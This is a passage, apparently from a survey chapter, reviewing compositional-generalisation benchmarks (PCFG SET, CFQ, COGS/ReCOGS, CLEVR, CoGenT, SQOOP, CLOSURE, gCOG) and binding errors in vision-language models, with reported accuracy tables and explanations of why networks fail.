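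All three networks lost at least 20 points when certain pairs of operations were missing from training. This is surprising because even the ordinary test should require a network to combine operations freely. Hupkes and colleagues suggest that the networks had learned some frequent pairs as single units. The localism test supports this: a typical network could solve "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E", although the answer is the same. No string in training had more than five letters, and a network that performed "echo" first would have to reverse six letters in both cases.

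The productivity failures differ from those on SCAN, where models often failed by stopping too early. Here only 22% of the LSTM's wrong answers, 6% of the convolutional network's and 8% of the transformer's were fragments of the right answer. Agreement on synonyms is high partly because two correct answers always agree. When at least one answer was wrong, the transformer gave the same answer to both versions only 34% of the time, and the other networks did so less often.

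The overgeneralisation test gives the best evidence that the networks learned something like rules. "Reverse echo A B C" should give C C B A, but Hupkes and colleagues changed the training data so that this pair of operations gave A B C C instead, and the networks never saw a regular answer for the pair. When such exceptions made up only 0.1% of an operation's occurrences, the transformer still gave the regular answer to 88% of them at one point in training. At 0.5%, the networks memorised the exceptions and hardly overgeneralised.

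### CFQ and maximum compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, addressed a different weakness of SCAN, which was that researchers chose by intuition which combinations to withhold from training, such as those with "jump" or "around right". Keysers and colleagues wanted to measure, for any split, how much the combinations in training differ from those in the test.

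Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ) has 239,357 questions, each paired with a query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. One question is "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" The query has to look for a person who is married to Rhodes and produced the film. The unnamed spouse links two relations, as Ben links Abe to Cal in the grandfather example. The network only writes the query and the database finds the person, so CFQ tests whether a model can express a chain of relations correctly, not whether it can infer a new relation from that chain. Placeholders such as M0 replace the names, so the network doesn't have to learn them.

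Keysers and colleagues call the single elements of a question atoms and their combinations compounds. In CFQ the atoms are the 443 rules of the program that generates the questions. (They count 38 such rules for SCAN.) A good split should have similar atoms in training and test but very different compounds. They measure the difference, or divergence, as

D = 1 − Σ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

where pₖ is the share of element k in the training set, qₖ is its share in the test set, and the sum runs over all elements. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no element in common. For atoms α is 0.5, which treats the two sets equally. For compounds α is 0.1, so that it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training than how often.

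Suppose that in a toy dataset, half the training questions are "Who directed M0?" and half are "Did M1 produce M0?", while half the test questions are "Who produced M0?" and half are "Did M1 direct M0?". Each pattern and each verb is as common in the training set as in the test set, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination of pattern and verb occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

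Now let the two test combinations make up 5% of the training questions each, and reduce the original two to 45% each. The atoms are still balanced. The compound divergence becomes

1 − 2 × 0.05^0.1 × 0.5^0.9 ≈ 0.21

With α at 0.5, it would have been 0.68. So a few training examples of a combination are enough to make that combination count as largely familiar.

In the real dataset each question contains many overlapping compounds, so no split can separate them all. A program builds the training and test sets one question at a time, choosing questions that raise compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The resulting "maximum compound divergence" splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.7, compared with 0.18 for a split of CFQ by output length.

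Keysers and colleagues trained three networks on about 96,000 questions and applied the same method to SCAN. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three maximum-divergence splits.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
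| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

They also made splits with intermediate divergences. Accuracy fell as divergence rose, and compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy. The difference in length between training and test examples accounted for at most 22%. According to *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up study of the same dataset, the relationship also holds for architectures designed for compositional generalisation.

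A learner with the right rules would not be affected by compound divergence, because it would need only the atoms. The steady decline is consistent with a learner that relies on similarity to its training examples, and so are the errors. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, the best network ignored "female" in "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?"

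A maximum-divergence split mixes many kinds of new combination, so a low score is not enough to tell which rule a network lacks. Kim and Linzen (2020) made this criticism in *COGS* and designed a dataset in which every test case targets a particular feature of English.

### COGS: new words in old structures, and new structures

In COGS a network translates a sentence into a logical form, a notation that states who did what to whom. "A cat smiled" becomes

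cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)

Here x_1 is a cat, x_2 is an event of smiling, and x_1 is the agent of that event. Each number is the position of a word in the sentence, counting from zero.

The training set has 24,155 examples. The generalisation test has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 cases, 18 of them lexical. A lexical case puts a familiar word into a familiar structure in which it has not appeared. "Hedgehog", for instance, occurs in one training sentence, as a subject, and the network must interpret it as an object in the test. The other three cases are structural, which means the sentence structure itself is new. For example, clauses are nested at most two deep in training but three to twelve deep in the test.

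| Kind | Example in training | Example in the test | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. | 99 | 48 |
| Lexical | Henry liked a cockroach. | The cockroach ate the bat. | 87 | 51 |
| Lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. | 31 | 18 |
| Lexical | Paula (the name alone) | The child helped Paula. | 0 | 0 |
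| Structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. | 0 | 0 |
| Structural | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. | 0 | 0 |
| Structural | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table. | Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor. | 0 | 2 |

The scores are percentages of fully correct logical forms, averaged over five runs. Overall, the transformer got 35% of the generalisation sentences right and the LSTM 32%, though both got at least 96% right on ordinary test sentences. A second LSTM, which read each sentence in both directions, scored 16%.

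When Kim and Linzen gave the networks 100 training examples of each critical word instead of one, the transformer's overall score rose to 63%. Only the lexical cases improved, because the structural cases don't depend on particular words. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates, which seems a fair account of why they are easier.

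A model that solves every lexical case in COGS and no structural one scores 18/21, or 85.7%. Csordás and colleagues used better training settings to raise a transformer's COGS score to 81%, but according to a later survey of published scores, the model got 95% of the lexical cases and 0% of the structural ones.

### Whether the notation causes the failures

That survey comes from *ReCOGS*, in which Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) argue that the zeros are due more to the notation than to the networks. A logical form is one way of writing down a meaning, and some of its details are arbitrary. Variable names are an example, but COGS marks an answer wrong if it uses x_4 where the key has x_3.

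Wu and colleagues first removed symbols that carry no information, namely the "x" and the underscore before each number. This raised their transformer's score from 62% to 81% on sentences whose object was a name it had seen only in isolation. They suspect that the cause is frequency. In the training data, "x" follows a comma 44,846 times, whereas "Emma", the most common name, does so 4,279 times. A network that has learned to write "x" after a comma will tend to do so even where a name belongs.

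Wu and colleagues then turned to deeper nesting. Deeper sentences are also longer, so they require position numbers that never occur in training. Kim and Linzen had considered this explanation for the failures and rejected it as incomplete, because only 0.5% of the errors on these cases had the right structure but the wrong numbers, while in 90% the network had stopped too early. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples end to end and renumbered the variables, which gave the networks long outputs without deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added, both the LSTM and the transformer handled the deeper sentences far better than any published model had. The networks had mostly lacked practice with long outputs, much as on SCAN's length split.

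Modified subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned", were harder. In training, phrases like "on the table" follow only objects, which come late in the sentence and so have high numbers. Wu and colleagues moved some objects to the front ("The box in the tent Emma was lent") and added the filler word "um" to some sentences to shift the numbering. The transformer's accuracy rose from 0% to 20.5% and the LSTM's to 8.7%.

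Accuracy rose much further, to 83% and 89%, when they added sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze" and used the existing label for modifiers in the logical form. But besides changing the numbering, these sentences show the network subjects with modifiers. When the added phrases had a new label instead, the scores were 25% and 55%.

ReCOGS, the revised dataset, includes the harmless changes, replaces the position numbers with random ones, and accepts any consistent naming of the variables. On modified subjects, the LSTM scored 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%. Restoring the position numbers raised overall scores on ReCOGS, so the old notation had also made the task somewhat easier for the networks. The objection explains most of the failure on nested clauses, but only part of the failure on modified subjects.

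The test on modified subjects may also be unfair. A learner that sees modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them, since many languages treat subjects and objects differently. Kim and Linzen acknowledge that children get better evidence, having found 13 sentences with a modified subject and over 100 with a modified object in a collection of speech to children. In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts likewise argue that the gap between an easy COGS task and one that defeats every current model reflects deep properties of the tasks.

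Changing the notation can also make a test too easy. Other researchers had introduced a version of COGS without variables. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites scores on this version of over 95% for lexical cases and 10% for structural ones, compared with about 90% and nearly 0% in the original notation. Wu and colleagues point out that the variable-free version turns "A zebra needs to walk" into a form that means "A zebra needs a zebra to walk". The two zebras could be different animals, so a model can get a perfect score without tracking whether they are the same one.

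### Words that pretrained models already know

Pretrained models have the same advantage on the lexical cases as on SCAN's withheld "jump", because their pretraining data almost certainly includes sentences with "hedgehog" as an object. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, argued that these models' high scores are therefore inflated. The remedy is to replace the critical words with ones that cannot have occurred in pretraining. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) extended their experiment and confirmed that pretrained models did much worse with the replaced words, while models without pretraining did about as well as before.

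An earlier study limits how much this objection can explain. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) pretrained some models only on languages other than English and others only on computer code. Both groups generalised significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch, although both tasks are in English. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered scores. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something more general than exposure to the test words. Code contains English words in its names and comments, so the results for other languages are stronger evidence of this.

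Prior exposure also makes the structural failures more informative. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, the pretrained model T5 scored 97% on the lexical cases and 0% on modified subjects. Its pretraining text contained many sentences with modified subjects, but it could not translate them into a notation whose training examples had modifiers only on objects.

In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) call SCAN, COGS and PCFG SET a poor fit for today's language models because their controlled splits were designed for models trained from scratch.

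### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in 2026

The May 2026 study by Fu and Liu, whose SCAN results appeared above, also covers COGS, CFQ and GeoQuery. In GeoQuery, the model translates questions about geography, such as "What states border Texas?", into database queries. One of its splits withholds whole query templates from training, and another tests on longer queries. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the CFQ figures are averages over the three maximum-divergence splits.

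| Model and training | COGS | GeoQuery, templates | GeoQuery, length | CFQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation only | 81.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all-or-nothing reward | 83.9 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 83.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, partial credit | 82.9 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation only | 82.1 | 73.7 | 28.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, all-or-nothing reward | 83.2 | 75.3 | 32.1 | 80.5 |
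| Qwen-2.5-7B, partial credit | 83.2 | 77.9 | 33.8 | 80.8 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score in the table by one to six points. The all-or-nothing reward worked about as well as partial credit, except on SCAN's length split with Llama, where it scored 18.5% and partial credit scored 23.4%.

Accuracy has changed most since 2019 on CFQ, rising from below 20% to about 80%. Imitation alone accounts for nearly all of that gain, so the improvement must come mainly from the larger, pretrained models. Coverage has not changed, since Fu and Liu used the original splits. However, CFQ has been public for years, and some of its questions may have been in the pretraining text.

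All six COGS scores lie below 85.7%, the score of a model that solves every lexical case and no structural one. They are therefore compatible with complete failure on new sentence structures, and overall accuracy alone cannot show whether a model handles any of them. The lexical failures seen in 2020 have largely disappeared, at least for words that may have appeared in a model's pretraining data, but modified subjects remain a problem even in the fairer notation of ReCOGS.

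Fu and Liu also looked for signs of shortcuts in the wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. They counted how often each three-symbol sequence in these answers occurred in training, leaving out sequences that belonged to the correct answer. Models trained only by imitation used the frequent sequences more than models trained with rewards did, so they were falling back on familiar fragments, as the 2019 networks had on PCFG SET.

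As on SCAN, reinforcement learning mostly changed which answer the model ranked first. On one of the harder CFQ splits, Llama's first answer was right 77.9% of the time after imitation and 83.4% after partial-credit training. But at least one of ten sampled answers was right 83.3% of the time after imitation and 83.6% after partial-credit training.

Models still fail most clearly on longer outputs. Every model got fewer than half of the longer GeoQuery queries right. On SCAN, reinforcement learning helped most on outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22. Accuracy fell for longer outputs whichever way Fu and Liu trained the models.

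## CLEVR and CLOSURE: questions about objects in generated scenes

SCAN, COGS and CFQ consist only of text, but in CLEVR a model answers questions about images of simple objects, such as "What material is the cylinder left of the large sphere?" The model may answer wrongly because it misjudges what is in the image, or because it recognises everything correctly but combines the steps of the question wrongly.

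Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) named the CLEVR dataset partly after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reacting to cues from the people watching it. They suspected that programs answering questions about photographs were doing something similar. Such a program may answer "snow" to "What covers the ground?" only because people mostly ask this about snowy pictures.

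### How CLEVR generates its questions

Each CLEVR object has one of three shapes (cube, sphere or cylinder), two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, which makes 96 kinds of object. A scene contains three to ten objects in random positions. The spatial relations are "left", "right", "behind" and "in front", and a program computes them from the objects' positions on the ground and the direction of the camera. Objects can also be related by a shared property, such as size or colour. The dataset has 100,000 pictures and about a million questions.

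Every question comes with a program, a series of simple operations that gives the correct answer when a computer runs it on a description of the scene. (CLEVR later inspired CLUTRR, the text dataset about family relations.) Suppose that five objects stand in a row, listed here from left to right:

| Object | Size | Colour | Material | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | small | red | metal | cylinder |
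| B | large | blue | rubber | cube |
| C | large | green | metal | sphere |
| D | small | brown | rubber | sphere |
| E | large | grey | rubber | cylinder |

The program for "What material is the cylinder left of the large sphere?" runs like this:

1. Start with all the objects: A, B, C, D, E.
2. Keep the large ones: B, C, E.
3. Keep the spheres: C.
4. Find everything to the left of C: A, B.
5. Keep the cylinders: A.
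6. Report the material of A: metal.

After steps 3 and 5, the program also checks that exactly one object remains. If the scene had two large spheres, "the large sphere" would be ambiguous, and the generator would discard the question. It also discards questions with superfluous parts. For example, if the scene had only one cylinder, the words "left of the large sphere" would not be needed to identify it.

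The generator keeps the possible answers to each kind of question about equally common to discourage guessing. A recurrent network that saw the questions but not the pictures answered colour questions correctly about 12.5% of the time, which is chance for eight colours. It got 42% of counting questions right because the generator could not fully balance those answers.

### The first results and the CoGenT split

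The best network that Johnson and colleagues tested in 2016 combined a recurrent network for the question with a convolutional network for the picture, and used attention to select regions of the picture. It was fairly good at naming an object's properties but could not compare two objects. On questions like "Is the cube the same size as the sphere?", every network scored about 50%, no better than chance.

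Many of the correct answers did not depend on relations either. In the example scene, a network can find the right cylinder by looking in the left half of the picture and ignoring the sphere. When Johnson and colleagues left out the questions that can be solved this way, the best network did significantly worse at naming properties. Some steps in a question's program may also have no effect on the answer. If object E were metal too, "metal" would be the right answer whichever cylinder the network picked. Accuracy fell as the number of steps that affected the answer rose, but it was unrelated to the total number of steps.

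The CoGenT split tests systematicity by changing which colours a shape may have between training and test. In training, all cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In the test, the two shapes swap colours. Spheres come in all eight colours in both. On questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder, the best network's accuracy dropped from 85% to 51%, while its accuracy on spheres hardly changed. A network that answered only with a shape's training colours would score zero on the swapped shapes, so the bias towards those colours was strong but not complete.

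Questions about material were much less affected. The best network dropped from 90% to 81%, and the others did not drop at all. The training scenes included cubes of both materials and red objects of both materials, so a red metal cube was new only in its combination of colour and shape, which did not matter for the answer. CoGenT remained hard for later models. *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) reports scores between 72.7% and 77.3% on the new combinations for three networks built from separate modules.

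CoGenT changes the images but not the questions, so it cannot separate errors in interpreting the question from errors in perceiving the image. A network may interpret "What colour is the cube?" correctly and still misperceive a red cube because no red cubes appeared in its training images.

### SQOOP and the wiring of module networks

In *Systematic Generalization*, Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018) kept the pictures alike and withheld combinations of words instead. Each picture in their dataset, SQOOP, shows five letters or digits scattered at random. Every question has the form "Is there an X R a Y?", where R is "left of", "right of", "above" or "below". X and Y are different characters from a set of 36, so there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions.

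In the hardest version, training pairs each X with only one Y, which leaves 144 questions for training and 4,896 for the test. Easier versions give each X two, four, eight or 18 partners. Training always has a million examples, so the same few questions appear with very many pictures. When the correct answer is "no", the picture still contains X, Y, something else that X is left of, and something else that is left of Y, so a model has to check whether X is left of Y.

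The study's main subject was the neural module network, a design that Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016. Such a network has no fixed structure. For each question, it assembles a new network from small trainable parts, or modules, much as a programmer assembles a program from functions. A SQOOP question needs three modules, one for X, one for Y and one for the relation. Bahdanau and colleagues connected them in two ways:

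- In a tree, the X module and the Y module each read the picture, and the relation module combines their outputs.
- In a chain, the X module reads the picture, the Y module receives the output of the X module, and the relation module receives the output of the Y module.

The tree answered almost every new question correctly, even in the hardest version. The chain did little better than chance, even when each X had 18 partners in training. The chain could learn the task, since it did well on new pictures when training included all 5,040 questions.

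The wiring makes such a difference because it determines what each module can learn. In the tree, the two object modules can each learn to locate a character, and the relation module can compare the two locations regardless of which characters are there. In the chain, the Y module receives only the X module's output, not the picture. If training pairs each X with one Y, a Y module is trained on the output of very few X modules. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave every module in the chain the picture as well, the chain improved to about the level of general-purpose networks.

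They tested several of these general-purpose networks, which have the same structure for every question. FiLM uses the question to rescale the features it extracts from the picture. MAC works in 12 steps, each of which attends to part of the question and part of the picture. In the hardest version, FiLM got 35% of the answers wrong and MAC 14%, though both made almost no errors when training covered all the questions. MAC's 14% is an average over runs that differed widely. Only three of 15 runs found the systematic solution, with an error rate of about 0.5%. In these runs, one step had come to attend to X and another to Y.

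Bahdanau and colleagues had chosen the tree because they knew the task, so they also tested whether a network could learn it. They built a network that assigned probabilities to the tree and the chain and adjusted them during training. When the tree started with a probability of 90%, the error rate stayed below 1% in the hardest version. When it started with 10%, the error rate was 32% with one type of module and 48% with another. They point out that even 10% would be a very lucky start on a more realistic task, which has far more possible arrangements.

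In another experiment they fixed the tree but made the network learn which word should go to which module. The error rate was 27% when each X had one partner, 3% when it had two and 0.2% when it had 18. One additional partner per character did most of the work. The variety within each picture matters as well. The 2021 study of module networks found that SQOOP became harder with two characters per picture instead of five, because fewer characters then appear together. (Later controlled studies varied visual training data on a larger scale.)

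### Seven new contexts for "the same size as"

CLEVR's ordinary test had meanwhile become easy, with FiLM reaching 97% and MAC 98.5%. *CLOSURE* (Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues, 2019) tested whether models this accurate could use familiar phrases in unfamiliar places. It used phrases that identify an object by a property it shares with another, such as "the same size as the red cube". CLEVR's questions contain many of these phrases but never use them in comparisons between two objects, nest them with spatial phrases, or join them to another description with "and" or "or".

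CLOSURE puts the phrases in those places. Each of its seven tests has 3,600 questions, which use pictures from CLEVR and only familiar words. In the test names, "mat" stands for a phrase about a matching property and "spa" for a spatial phrase.

| Test | Example of the new context |
|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | Is there a sphere that is the same colour as the cube left of the cylinder? |
| embed_mat_spa | Is there a cube behind the sphere that is the same size as the cylinder? |
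| compare_mat | There is another sphere that is the same size as the red cube; is its material the same as the cylinder's? |
| compare_mat_spa | As above, but ending "the same as that of the cylinder left of the blue cube?" |
| and_mat_spa | What colour is the cube that is behind the sphere and is the same size as the cylinder? |
| or_mat | How many things are cubes or spheres that are the same size as the red object? |
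| or_mat_spa | How many things are cubes left of the sphere or cylinders that are the same colour as the red object? |

For the five objects above, the answer to the or_mat question is 2. "The same size as" applies only to the spheres, as a spatial phrase would in CLEVR's own "or" questions, so the cube, B, counts regardless of its size. The red object, A, is small, and D is the only small sphere, so D also counts. A model that ignored the size phrase would count both spheres and answer 3.

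The next table gives the percentage accuracy of models trained only on CLEVR, averaged over five or ten runs. NS-VQA and the two module networks, Tensor-NMN and Vector-NMN, use programs. Here the module networks were given the correct program for each question, while NS-VQA generated its own.

| Test | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor-NMN | Vector-NMN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| embed_spa_mat | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
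| embed_mat_spa | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 | 79.3 | 98.7 |
| compare_mat | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 | 90.7 | 98.5 |
| compare_mat_spa | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 98.4 |
| and_mat_spa | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| or_mat | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 | 44.8 | 91.5 |
| or_mat_spa | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 | 47.9 | 88.6 |

For comparison, Bahdanau and colleagues scored each model on the most similar CLEVR questions, which have a spatial phrase where the CLOSURE questions have a matching phrase. On the CLEVR questions corresponding to or_mat, FiLM scored 91.0%, MAC 95.3% and NS-VQA 100%.

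Some of the CLOSURE scores are closer to chance than they look. The answers in the two "or" tests are always 1, 2 or 3, in equal numbers, so guessing would score 33%. FiLM's 34.4% on or_mat means it could hardly do these questions at all. The comparison questions have yes-or-no answers, so FiLM and MAC's scores of about 66% are also not far above chance.

Every model did well on embed_spa_mat. One likely reason is that the matching phrase keeps the position it has in CLEVR, where it describes the object the question is about. Only the phrase nested inside it is new. In the other six tests, the matching phrase moves to a new position, so they come closer to testing Hadley's strong systematicity.

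Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering* that the embed_mat_spa test is flawed because its questions are ambiguous. In "a cube behind the sphere that is the same size as the cylinder", either the cube or the sphere could be the one that matches the cylinder's size, but CLOSURE's answers assume it is the sphere. When Bogin and colleagues accepted either reading, as long as a model was consistent, MAC still averaged only 72.4% over the seven tests and FiLM 60.1%.

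### Wrong programs and modules that do not fit together

NS-VQA fails only at translating questions into programs. A recurrent encoder-decoder network does the translation, and hand-written code runs the program on a symbolic list of the objects in the scene. The translator was the only component that learned in this experiment. NS-VQA scored 100% on the similar CLEVR questions, so its scene descriptions and code must be sound, and when it answers an or_mat question wrongly, the translator has written the wrong program. Similar networks failed in much the same way on SCAN, where they mistranslated new combinations of familiar words. The 69.5% is an average over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points, even though they had the same training data.

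Tensor-NMN was given the correct program, so translation errors cannot explain its 44.8% on or_mat. Its modules must have failed to work together in a new arrangement. Each module passes the next a tensor, a three-dimensional block of numbers with a separate list of values for each region of the picture. A block that large can hold far more than the answer to one step, including traces of earlier steps that later modules may come to rely on. In CLEVR, the "or" module only receives blocks from descriptions without a matching phrase. On or_mat, one of its two inputs comes from a description with one, and the module was never trained on the traces that such a phrase leaves.

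Vector-NMN, which Bahdanau and colleagues designed to test this idea, reduces the output of each module to a short list of numbers by keeping only the largest value of each feature across the picture. This raised accuracy on or_mat to 91.5%, close to the 92.7% that the network scored on similar CLEVR questions. Unlike in its predecessor, all the modules in Vector-NMN receive the picture as input, and they share most of their weights. Neither of these changes was enough to close the gap without the reduction to a short list, so the narrow connection between modules seems to matter most. It only helps with the right program, though, and Vector-NMN scored 64.9% when a learned translator produced the program.

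This is surprising after SQOOP, where modules that exchanged large blocks generalised almost perfectly. Bahdanau and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy. A possible reason is that a SQOOP tree has the same shape for every question and only its words are new, whereas CLOSURE requires the network to connect its modules in new ways.

### Adding 36 examples per test

Bahdanau and colleagues also added 36 examples of each test to the training data, 252 in all, and repeated them 300 times so that they made up about a tenth of it. When the examples came with their programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on every test. When they came with only answers, NS-VQA had to find the programs by trial and error. It then scored almost perfectly on six tests but only 51.2% on and_mat_spa, because the translator assigned the correct programs such low probability that the search never tried them.

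MAC uses no programs and adjusts its weights directly. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on and_mat_spa and from 75.2% to 91.3% on or_mat. On compare_mat it reached only 80.7%, compared with 99.2% on similar CLEVR questions. Networks had improved just as gradually on SCAN when "jump" commands were added.

Bogin and colleagues got a better result without extra examples. Their network computes the meaning of a question phrase by phrase. It combines two shorter phrases into a longer one and estimates which objects the longer phrase refers to, without access to the rest of the question. It learns how to split questions into phrases using only the correct answers as training signal. It scored 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE.

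Much of this came from restricting what each phrase can draw on. When Bogin and colleagues let the representation of every word depend on the whole question, accuracy on CLEVR stayed at 98.9%, so the drop showed up only on CLOSURE, where accuracy fell to 87.5% and varied widely between runs. Russin and colleagues had found something similar on SCAN when they let information about neighbouring words leak into one of their model's two streams.

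Bogin and colleagues also examined 25 of their network's errors on each dataset. On CLEVR, 84% were visual, such as mistaking a metal object for a rubber one. On CLOSURE, visual errors and failed comparisons together made up 60%, and 36% came from dividing the question into the wrong phrases, sometimes because the question was ambiguous. On questions that people had written about CLEVR pictures, the network scored 76.2% after further training, and MAC scored 81.5%. Some of those questions do not suit the phrase-by-phrase method because they do not break down into phrases about objects. To find the most common shape in a picture, for example, a model has to group the objects by shape and count each group, but no part of the question mentions the groups.

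### Grounded SCAN and deeper instructions

CLOSURE's questions are hardly longer than CLEVR's, so they mostly test systematicity. Grounded SCAN, a 2020 dataset, places SCAN-like commands in a world with objects, where the correct actions depend on the scene as well as the words. Bogin and colleagues list it among the datasets on which models do poorly with new combinations.

*On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning* (Ito, Dan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related dataset, gCOG, that also tests productivity. A simple instruction is to check whether a grid contains an orange "t". A more complex one makes one task depend on the result of another, such as finding the blue "z" if there is a pink "t" and otherwise naming the shape of the green object. These conditions can nest to any depth. The networks received each object's colour, shape and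 position as symbols instead of pixels, so errors in visual recognition could not explain their mistakes.

Ito and colleagues trained six kinds of network from scratch. The networks that could use the instruction to direct attention to the objects performed well with up to 40 irrelevant objects after training with at most five, and they handled new combinations of tasks reasonably well. None of the six could follow instructions nested more deeply than those in training, and making the transformers larger did not help.

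### Binding in pretrained vision-language models

Vision-language models combine a network that processes images with a large language model. Research on the mistakes they make with images of several objects often centres on the binding problem. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) defines binding as the ability to tell which features belong to which objects. A model makes a binding error if it detects "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" but mistakes a red circle and a blue square for a blue circle and a red square. Smolensky's tensor products addressed the same problem in sentences, where a network has to keep track of, for example, who loves whom.

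People also make binding errors when they see a picture only briefly. According to Anne Treisman's feature integration theory, people bind features by attending to one location at a time. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) notes that vision-language models process all parts of an image in parallel, with no such explicit step, and may therefore make the same errors.

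A test of binding has to prevent a model from succeeding by checking each feature separately. The scenes in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) contain other objects with the target's colour and others with its shape, but only the target has both. The researchers also made 9,366 pairs of pictures by swapping a colour or shape between the target and another object. The two pictures in each pair contain the same number of each colour and shape, and differ only in which colours go with which shapes.

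*Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (Fu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with people on the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test. The test has 23 visual concepts, each involving two to six abstract figures. In one concept, for example, two figures have the same shape. A model sees up to nine labelled examples of a concept and decides whether a new picture fits it. Fu and colleagues generated new pictures for the experiment, so no model could have seen them before.

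The five models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, GPT-4V, and two open models, InternVL2.5-38B and Qwen2-VL-72B. People did significantly better than all five, and the models did no better when they wrote out their reasoning. Both people and models did worse as the number of figures rose, and with six figures, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the models struggle more with separating a crowded picture into objects than with relations. They cite a 2024 experiment in which vision-language models solved visual analogies when the objects were presented separately, but not reliably when the same objects appeared in one image.

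In another experiment, they gave the image generator DALL-E 3 prompts such as "a tiger chasing a rabbit" and reversed versions such as "a rabbit chasing a tiger". People judged that its pictures matched the reversed prompts significantly less often. As Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected, someone who can imagine the first scene can also imagine the second, but DALL-E 3 often could not draw it. The difference was greatest for relations like "chasing" and "on", and almost absent for "near", where swapping the objects does not change the scene.

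### Pointing to one object at a time

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) looked for the source of binding errors inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from 2025. The model's internal representations of objects that shared a feature, such as a green T and a green L, partly overlapped. Similar overlap lets a network recognise new combinations of colour and shape. But when the model searched for a green T, its attention also went to green Ls and red Ts. On this view, binding errors are a side effect of representing objects compositionally. A network with an unrelated representation for every combination would avoid this confusion, but it would have no basis for handling new combinations.

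The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of the model to search for a coloured letter among 50. One version answered directly, while the other first listed every object's coordinates, colour and shape. Training used six combinations, such as a blue H, and the test used ten others made from the same colours and letters. Each training picture contained at most one target.

Both versions were nearly perfect when the test pictures also had one target. Only the version that listed the objects still succeeded with more targets, even though that should make the task easier. The other had evidently learned a shortcut, perhaps looking for an object unlike all the rest, which works for one blue H but not for thirty. Similarly, when both versions were trained to count objects in pictures with at most ten, the version that pointed to each object generalised well to larger numbers, while the direct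 version's accuracy fell to 0%. The remedy was narrow because the researchers had to generate pointing examples for each task.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, also found that vision-language models have some means of binding. They track objects using an internal index of position, and make binding errors when this index fails.

Some failures in crowded scenes are not binding errors. *InfiniBench* (2025) varied the number of objects in generated scenes from 5 to 50, and every model's accuracy fell markedly as objects were added. The paper attributes this to models counting the same object more than once as it reappeared in a video. Irrelevant objects caused only a slight drop, which probably came from the models sometimes picking out the wrong object.

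### Replacing the picture with coordinates

Giving a model the same scene without the picture is a direct way to separate seeing from reasoning. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) does this with scenes of four to eight objects, which are cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones. Each scene comes with a true or false statement about one of five relations: which of two objects is closer to the camera, which is taller, whether two objects touch, whether one lies between two others, and whether one would fit through the gap between two others.

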